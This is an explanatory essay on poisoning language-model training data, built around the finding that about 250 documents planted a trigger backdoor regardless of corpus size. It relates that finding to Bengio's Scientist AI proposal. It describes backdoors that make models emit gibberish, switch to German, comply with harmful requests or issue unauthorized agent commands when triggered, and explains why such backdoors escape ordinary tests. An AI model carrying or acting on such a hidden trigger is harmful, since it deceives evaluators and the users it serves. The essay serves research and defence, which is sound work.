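# Poisoning language models with a near-constant number of documents, and what it means for predictors trained on curated text

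## Next-token training, poisoned data and the Scientist AI proposal

Data poisoning means putting chosen documents into an AI system's training data to change what the system learns. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are vulnerable because their developers train them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training text, which is a very large amount for the largest models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of all four sizes they tested.

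That is a practical problem for anyone who trains on web text. It also bears on Scientist AI, a proposal for safe AI from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the nonprofit LawZero. The proposal rests partly on the claim that a system trained only to make honest predictions from a fixed body of data cannot have hidden aims. A few hundred poisoned documents might matter to that claim, for reasons that depend on how prediction training works and what a planted behaviour looks like.

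### How a language model learns from text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each entry a probability of coming next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a hypothetical model that, after "So long and thanks for", assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

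The model acquires its probabilities in next-token pretraining, which trains it to predict each next token in a large corpus. At every position, the training program computes a penalty called log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, and if it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. The loss would be 13.8 if the model had given the actual token a probability of one in a million, and zero if it had given it a probability of 1. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that lowers the loss.

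Developers track the average of this penalty over many tokens. Its names include cross-entropy loss and log-perplexity, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) treats as the same thing. Perplexity, which recurs in the poisoning experiments, is the exponential of this average. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1% would have a perplexity of 100, so a high perplexity means that the model gave the actual text a very low probability per token.

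The formula computes loss the same way for true and false sentences. The model lowers its loss by giving high probability to whatever the corpus contains, including text that somebody wrote for models to learn. The author's identity and motives matter only to the extent that they help predict the words.

Developers then turn the pretrained model into an assistant or agent through further training, called post-training, which works mostly with what the model learned in pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, describes the many methods of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing a predictor trained on a very large corpus. Anything an outsider teaches the predictor is therefore initially present in every system built on it, though later training may weaken or remove it.

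### Poisoning, triggers and backdoors

An attacker can get text into a training corpus without access to the developer's computers, by editing an encyclopedia article, publishing a web page or commenting on other people's pages, then waiting for web crawlers to collect it. Most of this text will not reach the final corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) puts the chance that a planted comment survives collection and filtering at about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final corpus would have to comment on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting.

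Some poisoning changes a model's behaviour for all users. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) wrote documents that consistently gave the wrong answer to factual comparisons, for instance that California is larger than Texas, and measured whether the finished model also preferred the wrong answer. Any user or tester who asks about the subject may see the effect of such an attack.

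A backdoor is more selective. It is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular piece of text or other feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be an odd string of characters that almost nobody would type by accident. Zhang and colleagues planted three kinds of backdoor. One made the model answer in gibberish, another made it repeat the text it had received, including text meant to stay private, and a third aimed to make it comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

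Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because, if none of the test inputs contains the trigger, a model with the backdoor can pass exactly as a clean one would. In the gibberish experiment, the poisoned models, even after post-training, produced gibberish in response to as many as 100% of the prompts that contained the trigger. On prompts without it, Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish the poisoned models' output from that of clean models by its perplexity. Average log loss on clean text also misses the backdoor, because that text doesn't contain the trigger.

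Running more tests of the same kind does little to help. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ different three-token sequences, so a tester who does not know which one the attacker chose has almost no chance of finding it. Souly and colleagues define the attack as aiming for a high success rate with the trigger and unchanged behaviour and abilities without it. Both a clean model and one with a well-made backdoor would therefore be expected to score well on a standard benchmark.

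### Poison count and poison rate

Researchers can state how much poison a corpus contains as a poison count, the number of poisoned documents, or as a poison rate, the share of all training text that is poisoned. For a single corpus the choice hardly matters, since either can be worked out from the other. But as a corpus grows, the same poison count corresponds to a lower poison rate.

The 250 poisoned documents in the experiments of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. In their standard runs, the smallest model (600 million parameters) trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest (13 billion parameters) on about 260 billion. Both figures follow the "Chinchilla-optimal" rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, once estimated to be the best use of computing power. The same 250 documents therefore made up 0.0035% of the smaller corpus and 0.00016% of the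 larger, a more than twentyfold drop.

Earlier studies of pretraining set the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1% for most of their work, which allows a billion poisoned tokens in every trillion. The table shows what such a budget implies, assuming each poisoned document has the average length of 1,680 tokens.

| Size of corpus | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
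|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 0.00004% | about 595,000 |

If the last column showed what an attack requires, large models would be safer than small ones, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to write more, eventually an absurd amount. The AI company Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the 2025 study, criticized the percentage assumption because it leads to experiments with volumes of poisoned content that would probably never exist in reality.

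The earlier experiments could not show whether an attack's success depends on the count or the rate of poisoned tokens, because Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens. Their gibberish attack survived post-training at a rate of only 0.001%, or one million tokens. Doing the same to a corpus of a trillion tokens would take ten million poisoned tokens if success depends on the rate, but still only one million if it depends on the count.

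### The Scientist AI proposal

Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind language models, leads the work on Scientist AI at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. The proposal responds to a worry about how developers build AI systems today. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio asks whether it is still wise to imitate humans, with their biases, moral weaknesses and capacity for deception, as machines approach human abilities. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace the danger to what they call implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Pretraining on human writing may teach a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Post-training may add to the problem when it rewards answers for their effect on the people who grade them.

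As a remedy, they propose building a system that estimates what is true and has no goals of its own. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor might return 0.05 for rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A language model's probabilities concern which words come next, so it can give a false sentence a high probability if people are likely to write it. To keep the two kinds of probability separate, the designers want to rewrite the training data so that a record of somebody's claim does not count as a record of its truth, a step they call contextualization.

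Separate computer code, open to inspection, would query the Predictor and control how its answers are used. The code could also use the Predictor as a guardrail, by having it estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate is too high. The design is unfinished. For example, Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for rewriting the data but leave the algorithm for later.

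The target at which the Predictor aims comes from Bayesian statistics. One begins with a prior, a set of starting beliefs in the form of probabilities. The posterior is the set of probabilities that follow from the prior once one takes the data into account. Suppose that a coin comes from a bag in which one coin in a hundred has heads on both sides. The prior probability that this coin is two-headed is 1%. Seven tosses all come up heads. A two-headed coin would produce that record every time and a fair coin once in 128 times, so the posterior probability of a two-headed coin is

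0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 ÷ 128) ≈ 0.56.

Two people who accept the same prior and the same record must arrive at the same 56%, because no step in the calculation depends on how either of them wants the coin to be.

The intuition behind the safety claim is that an answer's effect on the world plays no part in training. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest when its answers approximate the posterior and are "fixed by the prior, model class, and data", where the model class is the range of functions that the network could represent. LawZero illustrates the danger this should prevent with a Brazilian footballer who has to forecast the World Cup. He can make his forecast accurate by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A system trained with rewards for forecasts that came true after it published them might learn to do something similar. The Predictor's training signal measures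 only how well its probabilities fit a dataset that was complete before training began, so it can't improve its score by influencing the world. Bengio and colleagues add that a harmful plan would need many coordinated errors, which this kind of training gives no particular reason to expect.

A predictor that is honest in this sense can still be wrong. Suppose the experimenter actually tossed the coin fourteen times and got seven heads and seven tails, but somebody deleted the tails before handing over the record. Someone who doesn't know about the deletion will still correctly calculate a 56% probability from the record that the coin is two-headed, although the deleted tails rule that out. Bengio and colleagues are aware of the problem and require that nobody has adversarially curated the observations in the dataset. Their proposal therefore depends heavily on the people who prepare the data.

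The poisoning experiments are relevant here because ordinary next-token pretraining already has part of what the proposal asks for. The corpus is fixed, and the loss depends only on how well the model fits it, not on anything that happens afterwards. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe a language model trained on human text as not goal-directed, considered purely as a predictor of its corpus. Yet this kind of training produced the backdoors in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. A backdoor need not involve a goal of the model's own, since the aim behind it may belong entirely to the attacker. Even so, a Predictor used as a guardrail would let harmful actions through if it gave a low estimate of harm whenever a trigger appeared. The analogy is limited because the Predictor would train on rewritten data and towards a different target.

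Two questions follow. Does the corpus determine what a predictor learns so tightly that honest training cannot produce a hidden aim? And if the safety claim depends on a corpus without adversarial text, how small an amount must an audit be able to rule out?

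## What the near-constant count experiments found

To test whether an attack depends on the poison count or the poison rate, Souly and colleagues put the same number of poisoned documents into training corpora of different sizes. The largest corpus contained about forty times as much text as the smallest. If success depended on the rate, a number of documents that was barely enough for the smallest corpus should have failed in the largest.

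### Training 72 models from scratch

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text for its size. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and corpus, with corpora from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they made versions with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the corpus. Runs with identical settings can turn out differently, so they trained every version three times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training), for a total of 72 models.

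The experiments used the gibberish backdoor from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then randomly chosen tokens. The choice was partly practical, since researchers can test for gibberish at any point in pretraining. They can't do the same with a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because a pretrained model has not yet learned to refuse and will continue a harmful text with or without the trigger.

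To measure the effect, the team had each model continue 300 passages of clean text, both with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Without the trigger, perplexity stayed below about 30 for the two largest models. The team counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, since the text was noticeably worse at that point.

With 250 poisoned documents, the average rise at the end of training was more than 200 for every model size. With 100, the attack failed at every size. The table gives approximate results for the standard runs, read from Anthropic's published curves.

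| Model | Training tokens | Training tokens per poisoned document | Final rise in perplexity | Poisoned documents processed before the backdoor appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 48 million | about 240 | 150–250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 160 million | 410–520 | 100–200 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 560 million | 400–500 | 100–125 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 1 billion | 400–500 | 100–125 |

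The third and fourth columns are for runs with 250 documents. The 600-million-parameter model had the weakest backdoor and acquired it last, about three quarters of the way through training. A rate-based account predicts that this model would have the strongest backdoor, because its poison was the most concentrated.

With 500 documents, the differences between model sizes nearly vanished. All four models acquired the backdoor between about a quarter and halfway through training and finished with rises of roughly 355 to 460. The claim that model size makes no difference fits these runs better than the 250-document runs, in which the smallest model lagged behind.

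The runs with half and double the usual data separate the effect of corpus size from that of model size. In the standard runs the two grew together, and Souly and colleagues point out that bigger models can learn from fewer examples. Extra clean text might therefore have weakened the poison while extra parameters made up for it. But in the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents whether the corpus had 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The 2-billion-parameter model gave the same result across a fourfold range of corpus sizes.

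### Where the threshold could lie

The experiments tested just three poison counts, so the final results show only that the number of documents an attacker needs is above 100 and no higher than 250 for each model size. A 13-billion-parameter model might need 110 documents and a 600-million-parameter model 240, or the other way round, and the pattern of successes and failures would be the same.

In the two largest models, perplexity after the trigger began to climb once training had reached about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The count was nearly the same in runs with 250 poisoned documents in total and in runs with 500, although the 500-document runs had twice the poison rate and reached it in half the time. This suggests that the 100-document runs may have fallen just short of the number needed.

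The number of poisoned documents a model has processed when a backdoor appears may be lower than the number needed for the backdoor to last through training. In these runs, the model kept processing poisoned documents after the backdoor appeared. If the poisoning had stopped at 125 documents, later training on clean text might have removed the backdoor. Finding the threshold would take complete runs with, say, 125, 150 and 200 poisoned documents.

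Three seeds are too few to distinguish an attack that always works from one that usually does. An attack that worked 80% of the time would succeed in all three runs about half the time. Three failures at 100 documents also don't prove that 100 is never enough.

### What "near-constant" means

For a given behaviour, form of poisoned document and training method, each corpus has a smallest number of poisoned documents at which the attack usually succeeds. If success required a fixed poison rate, this number would grow in proportion to the corpus. "Near-constant" means that it changes very little while the corpus grows many times over. In the standard runs the corpus grew about 22-fold, and the number needed cannot have grown by more than a factor of 2.5, from just over 100 to 250.

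This is consistent with slow growth in the number of poisoned documents needed. If that number grew as a power of corpus size, the exponent could be as high as about 0.3, because 22 to the power 0.3 is about 2.5. Proportional growth would mean an exponent of 1, which the results rule out. The order in which the models acquired the backdoor shows no sign of growth, since the smallest model acquired it last.

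In the paper, 250 documents worked for one behaviour under one training recipe. Other experiments needed anything from a few dozen examples to several thousand, but in each case the number needed depended only weakly on the amount of clean data.

Measuring the poison in documents is partly a convention, since the main experiment did not test whether 125 documents of twice the length would have worked as well. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who could get only one web page into a corpus could make the page longer, which assumes that extra tokens in one document can replace additional documents. This is uncertain, because one of the follow-up experiments suggests that the way the poison is spread during training matters.

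### Switching languages in Pythia

That experiment belongs to a series on Pythia, a family of openly published models whose developers also released saved copies from many stages of training. Souly and colleagues took the 6.9-billion-parameter version and resumed its pretraining from the halfway point, with poison added to the training data. This took much less compute than starting from scratch, so they could try many more mixtures.

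The planted behaviour was also different. After the trigger, the model was supposed to switch from English to German. This requires it to keep writing sensibly in another language, whereas gibberish amounts to a collapse of its predictions. The team recorded the attack success rate, here the share of triggered passages in which the model switched. They also checked that it stayed in English when there was no trigger or only a similar-looking phrase.

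In one set of runs, the poison rate varied from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rates from all these runs fell on roughly the same curve when plotted against the number of poisoned samples processed so far. At any given point on that curve, the runs with lower poison rates had processed far more clean text.

The attack took more poisoned samples when they were packed more densely into training batches, the groups of texts that the program processes together before each adjustment of the parameters. A Pythia batch contains 1,024 passages. The researchers made 10%, 25% or 50% of the passages in a poisoned batch malicious, and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The frequency of poisoned batches hardly affected the number of poisoned samples needed. The researchers suspect that a model has to go through a certain number of parameter adjustments that involve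 poison, so packing many samples into one adjustment wastes some of them.

The difference between counting poisoned documents and counting the model adjustments that include them would rarely matter in a realistic attack on pretraining. With 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens, hardly any batch would contain more than one, so the two counts would be nearly the same.

The team also tested whether a model that has already trained on more clean text is harder to poison. They took copies of Pythia from three points in its training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, and trained each on up to ten batches of only poisoned text. With the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) held equal, all three had a high attack success rate after four batches, so the fourfold difference in earlier clean training had no visible effect. Four batches contain about 4,100 poisoned passages, so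 this result supports the claim that poisoning depends only weakly on the amount of clean data, but not the claim that anywhere near 250 poisoned documents are enough.

The poisoned model was hard to tell from a clean one by its abilities, since its scores on eight standard benchmarks differed from the original model's by at most one percentage point. At first it reacted to some phrases that only resembled the trigger, but further training on clean data soon corrected this. A backdoor planted early in training would therefore be harder to notice than one planted late.

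### How clean training wears a backdoor down

Continued clean pretraining also slowly weakened the backdoor. After five poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's training, the attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of later clean steps, so each further equal drop took more steps.

With other mixtures, attack success fell at different speeds, though it began near 100% in all of them. In one, it fell faster at first than in another but was higher after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues had only three such comparisons and drew no rule from them. Most of the clean training in these tests was also short. The minimum, 1,700 steps, is little more than 1% of Pythia's full schedule of 143,000, so the tests don't show what would happen if poison appeared early in a long run and was never repeated.

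Training aimed at the planted behaviour was far more effective. To simulate safety training, the team fine-tuned poisoned models, which means training them further on a smaller, specialized dataset. In each example, the user wrote in German and the assistant answered in English. With 2,000 of these examples, the attack's success rate in Pythia fell almost to zero. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team had also poisoned to switch languages, 100 examples brought the rate below 30%.

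These results may overstate how well the defence works, because the researchers who designed the safety training knew that the planted behaviour involved German. A real developer would not know what to train against. Whether planted behaviours survive ordinary post-training is a separate question, which other experiments test for harmful behaviours.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

Researchers can vary the amount of clean data much more widely in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because fine-tuning datasets are smaller. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with the trigger. The dataset combined ordinary instructions, harmful questions with refusals, and poisoned examples, which paired harmful questions and the trigger with compliant answers. Varying the dataset's total size between 1,000 and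 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

To put a figure on "little", the researchers had a program search for simple formulas that fitted their results. For Llama it found

success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*),

where *n* is the number of examples in the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned ones. Solving the formula for a success rate of 50% gives about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The attacker needs three more examples to overcome a hundred times as much data. In general the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*, which is extremely slow growth. The corresponding formula for Pythia's pretraining does not contain the size of the dataset at all.

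The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same points, and that small changes to the data or the permitted mathematical operations can produce a different formula. The formula therefore summarizes the range they tested well, but it is poor evidence about datasets far outside that range.

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave the language-switching backdoor a success rate above 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The harmful-compliance backdoor took more poisoned examples in GPT-3.5 than in Llama. The team could not tell why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of how the service trains models.

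Other training choices mattered more than the amount of clean data. Lowering the learning rate for GPT-3.5 by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Lower learning rates also raised the number needed for Llama. A count measured under one training recipe can therefore be several times too high or too low for another, and an attacker does not control the learning rate and usually would not know it.

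Order mattered too, and the attack worked best when the poison was spread evenly through the dataset, which is probably also how an outsider's contributions would be distributed. When all the poison came at the beginning, the clean examples that followed eventually removed the backdoor. When it all came at the end, 100 or more poisoned examples worked but 20 did not, even though 20 at the beginning had been enough to plant a backdoor at least temporarily. The clean fine-tuning had made the behaviour harder to learn, and the researchers have no good explanation for this.

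They also examined one poisoned Llama model more closely, which had trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger, 7% of those that carried a similar but incorrect phrase, and none of those without either. Its general abilities had declined, but the poison was not the cause. On an easy science test of 100 questions, the original model scored 95%, the poisoned one 75%, and a model fine-tuned on the same amount of clean data 50%.

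### Studies from 2026

Few groups can afford to pretrain a series of large models, so most of the later evidence comes from fine-tuning. *SilentCall* (2026), by Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, comes closest to a replication. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to work as a software agent and planted a backdoor that made it issue an unauthorized command alongside the one the user wanted. Across 161 runs, they independently varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181.

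Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. No run with fewer than 750 acquired the backdoor, even where 750 would have been nearly half the dataset, and success became common from about 1,000. When Pallakonda and colleagues sorted the same runs by the share of poison, they found no steady trend. This is good independent support, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

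The runs also suggest that the threshold for a successful attack can be blurred. With one combination of poisoned and clean data, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Their training losses differed by no more than 0.007, so a developer could not have told from the loss in which runs the attack had worked best.

Other fine-tuning studies found different thresholds. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter model went from barely detectable at 15 poisoned examples to more than 90% success at 23. A 7-billion-parameter model needed no more than 15 for the same reliability. The experiment used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Thresholds of about 20 and about 1,000 are both small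 next to a large corpus, but the fiftyfold gap shows that the threshold depends heavily on the behaviour, the model and the training method.

*SilentCall* and the LoRA study both fit the idea that clean data makes little difference to an attack, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which clean data helps the attacker. In the main experiment, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote lists of numbers, which contained no German. The researchers put a trigger in the prompts for these lists and fine-tuned another copy of the model on 5,000 of them. The copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, written without the German instruction or the trigger, to the training data, the copy answered 72% of triggered prompts in German and none of the others.

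Their explanation is that the trigger and the number task always occurred together in the poisoned examples, so those examples alone couldn't show which of the two the German went with. The clean examples contained the task without the trigger, which showed that the German went with the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues found that 31 of 36 successful backdoors almost never activated without the trigger when clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority. Clean data can thus help make a backdoor selective, which hides it from ordinary tests.

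The backdoor still required a minimum number of poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists and about 500 poisoned ones, the 8-billion-parameter model in the main experiment began to learn the German backdoor. Changing the amount of clean data did not compensate for having too few poisoned lists.

Clarke and colleagues also found that clean data does weaken the attack once a batch contains fewer than one poisoned example on average. This is hard to reconcile with the pretraining results. A Pythia batch holds about 2 million tokens, and the runs with 250 poisoned documents had one for every 48 million tokens in the smallest standard corpus and one for every billion in the largest. With batches of roughly that size, all of those models would have averaged far less than one poisoned document per batch, yet further dilution did not weaken the backdoor. The two studies differ in many ways, including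 the behaviour, the size of the dataset and the use of LoRA, and nobody can yet say which difference explains the disagreement.

### Results that limit the finding

The most direct contrary result comes from pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues used 250 documents to try to make agents run an attacker's command, and the success rate after post-training was 0.0% in models of three sizes. These were single runs, and both the behaviour and the test were more demanding than in the work of Souly and colleagues, who measured gibberish before any post-training. The results show that 250 documents are not enough for every purpose, but contradicting the near-constant count itself would require comparing several counts that work across several corpus sizes.

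*ToxScreen* (2026) adds that the same attack can succeed in one model and fail in another for no obvious reason. A backdoor that removed refusals worked well in models with 8 and 12 billion parameters but poorly in those with 4 billion or fewer. Another, which changed the sentiment of the model's answers, worked in models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed completely in those with 7 and 70 billion. Because results vary this much, it is risky to conclude that size never matters from tests on four sizes of one model design.

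Some poisoning uses no trigger, and its effects grow gradually with the poison rate. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much random corruption of the training text raises a model's perplexity on clean text. The damage followed a power law in the poison rate, with no threshold below which it disappeared. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports attempts to shift a model's preference between two named things. In a model with 65 million parameters, poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% moved the preference by 3, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points.

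Neither result shows that these attacks depend on the poisoning rate rather than the count, because in a corpus of fixed size a tenfold higher rate is also a tenfold higher count. But the gradual response makes sense if the poison has to compete with clean text on the same subject. The rest of the corpus also influences a model's ordinary preferences and the general quality of its prose, whereas a rare trigger appears almost nowhere outside the poison. So far, the near-constant count has been found only for triggered behaviour.

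### Extending the result to larger models

Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models with more than 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviours. An outside paper, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), accepts that the experiment makes the poisoning of data pipelines more plausible, but argues that success with gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex scheme for stealing data in a frontier model.

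The shape of the trend would make a large difference for a corpus of 26 trillion tokens, a hundred times larger than the largest one tested. If the number of documents needed is constant, 250 would still be enough to produce gibberish. If it grows as the 0.3 power of the corpus size, the fastest growth consistent with the successes and failures at 100 and 250 documents, the attacker would need up to about 1,000. If it grows in proportion to the corpus, the attacker would need up to 25,000. The experiments give good reason to reject proportional growth but no good way to choose between the other two possibilities. These rough estimates also assume that the trend continues unchanged over a hundredfold range that nobody has tested.

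The pattern could fail in either direction. The backdoor appeared earlier in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, and the larger model in the LoRA study had a lower threshold, which suggests that larger models may need less poison. Models trained for much longer relative to their size may need more, because the clean text would keep growing while the model's ability to learn from a few examples might not. The pretraining experiments provide little evidence about such models, since the two largest models trained on only 20 tokens per parameter and none of the 72 went beyond 40.

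## Why the number of documents matters more than their share

Next-token training lowers the average loss over the corpus, but the model makes a separate prediction for every context, and a rare trigger creates contexts that never occur in the clean text. A millionth of the text can therefore have more than a millionth of the influence on what the model predicts after the trigger, which helps explain why the number of documents needed stays nearly constant as the corpus grows.

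### The best prediction after a trigger

The total log loss on a corpus has one term for each token. Grouping the terms by context, meaning the text that comes before the token, gives

total loss = −Σ<sub>*c*</sub> Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *n*(*c*, *x*) ln *p*(*x* | *c*),

where *n*(*c*, *x*) is the number of times token *x* follows context *c* in the corpus, and *p*(*x* | *c*) is the probability that the model gives it. If the model could set its probabilities for each context independently, it would minimize the sum by matching the observed frequencies:

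*p*(*x* | *c*) = *n*(*c*, *x*) ÷ *n*(*c*),

where *n*(*c*) is the number of times context *c* occurs. Nothing in this formula refers to other contexts.

Suppose a trigger occurs only in poisoned documents. The counts that determine the best prediction after it then all come from those documents. Another trillion tokens of clean text would add terms to the total loss for other contexts but leave these counts unchanged. Averaging the loss divides the total by the size of the corpus, but the same probabilities still minimize it. The poisoned prediction is therefore the best one after the trigger whether poisoned documents make up a tenth of the corpus or a billionth.

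An informal comment on *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that clean data can "push back" against a planted behaviour, but not if the behaviour depends on a trigger that the clean data lacks.

The derivation treats the model as a table with an independent entry for every context. A real model computes all its predictions from the same parameters, so clean text on any subject could in principle alter what it predicts after the trigger. Long contexts also rarely repeat exactly, so the model has to generalize from the trigger in one document to the trigger in another. The formula gives the prediction with the lowest loss, but training may not find it.

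### How much the model gains

In the gibberish experiments, Souly and colleagues drew each token at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000. Even a model that predicts gibberish can at best assign each token a probability of about 1 in 200,000, which gives a loss of 12.2 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural). A model that predicts ordinary prose has a higher loss because it puts nearly all its probability on sensible continuations.

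Suppose a model without the backdoor has a loss 5 nats higher on each gibberish token, which means it gives each one a probability of about one in 30 million. Suppose also that after ten tokens it can predict more gibberish from the gibberish alone, so the trigger no longer helps. Under these assumptions, which are illustrative guesses, the backdoor lowers a model's total loss by 50 nats on each poisoned document and by 12,500 nats on 250 of them. Averaged over 260 billion tokens, that is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ nats per token.

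No developer would notice such a change in the average loss over the whole corpus. But the training program adjusts the parameters after each batch, using only that batch's loss. In a batch of 1,024 passages, a poisoned one contributes 1/1,024 of the loss, whether the corpus has 12 billion tokens or 12 trillion. At a fixed batch size, a larger corpus puts more clean batches between the poisoned documents but doesn't weaken the adjustment each one causes.

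### When a rule pays for itself

The example also allows a rough estimate of how few documents could be enough. Under the minimum description length principle, the best account of a dataset is the one that minimizes the combined length of its rules and the data encoded using them. Log loss measures the length of the encoded data, because a token with probability *p* takes −ln *p* nats to encode. An ideal learner would adopt a new rule as soon as it shortened the encoded data by more than the length of the rule itself.

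Here the rule is that random tokens follow the trigger. Specifying a trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 3 × ln 100,000, or about 35 nats. Describing what comes next, and how the rule fits with the rest of the model, takes more. If the whole rule takes 500 nats, about as much information as 90 characters of uncompressed text, ten poisoned documents are enough to make up for its length. With 250, the rule would be worth adopting even if it took up 2 kilobytes. The amount of clean text does not affect this comparison.

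A Bayesian would reach the same result by the method used earlier for the two-headed coin. A rule that takes 500 nats to describe has a prior probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, and each poisoned document multiplies the odds in its favour by e⁵⁰. After ten documents the odds are even, and after eleven the rule is nearly certain.

Mathematical results for much simpler systems also suggest that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned sample can be enough to backdoor either kind of model. It also reviews an older bound in which the number of poisoned samples needed depends on the complexity of the classifier and the error one will accept, but not on the amount of clean data.

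### Why real training needs more documents

By this standard, the models in the pretraining experiments learned slowly, because even the fastest needed about 100 documents to show the backdoor. Pretraining has no step that compares how much a rule improves prediction with how much complexity it adds. It usually processes each document once and adjusts the parameters slightly each time.

In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) describe learning a rare fact as progress towards a threshold. Each exposure moves the parameters slightly, and the model recalls the fact once the total movement is large enough. Lu and Zhang trained small models, with about 40 million parameters, on a billion tokens of web text mixed with invented biographies. Each invented person appeared between 1 and 256 times. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and recall rose from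 20% to 80% as exposures increased from roughly 10 to 100. These counts are of the same order as the 100 to 125 poisoned documents at which the larger models began to produce gibberish, although learning a fact about a person differs from learning a backdoor.

Lu and Zhang were mainly interested in low-precision arithmetic, which developers use to save computing power. Models trained with 4-bit numbers needed 52% more exposures to reach the same recall, although their loss on held-out web text was only 2% higher. Rounding errors add noise to each adjustment, and Adam, the standard method for computing adjustments, takes smaller steps when its input is noisier. If backdoors behave like these facts, installing one could take noticeably different numbers of poisoned documents in two training runs with almost the same loss curve.

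The threshold model correctly predicts the direction of the learning-rate effect but not its size. If each exposure moved the parameters a sixteenth as far, sixteen times as many exposures should be needed. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to a sixteenth, the number needed rose only 4.5-fold. The threshold model fits better with their suspicion that poison works best when spread over many separate adjustments. Adam limits how far a single adjustment can move the parameters, so a batch full of poison cannot have the same effect as many batches with one poisoned document each.

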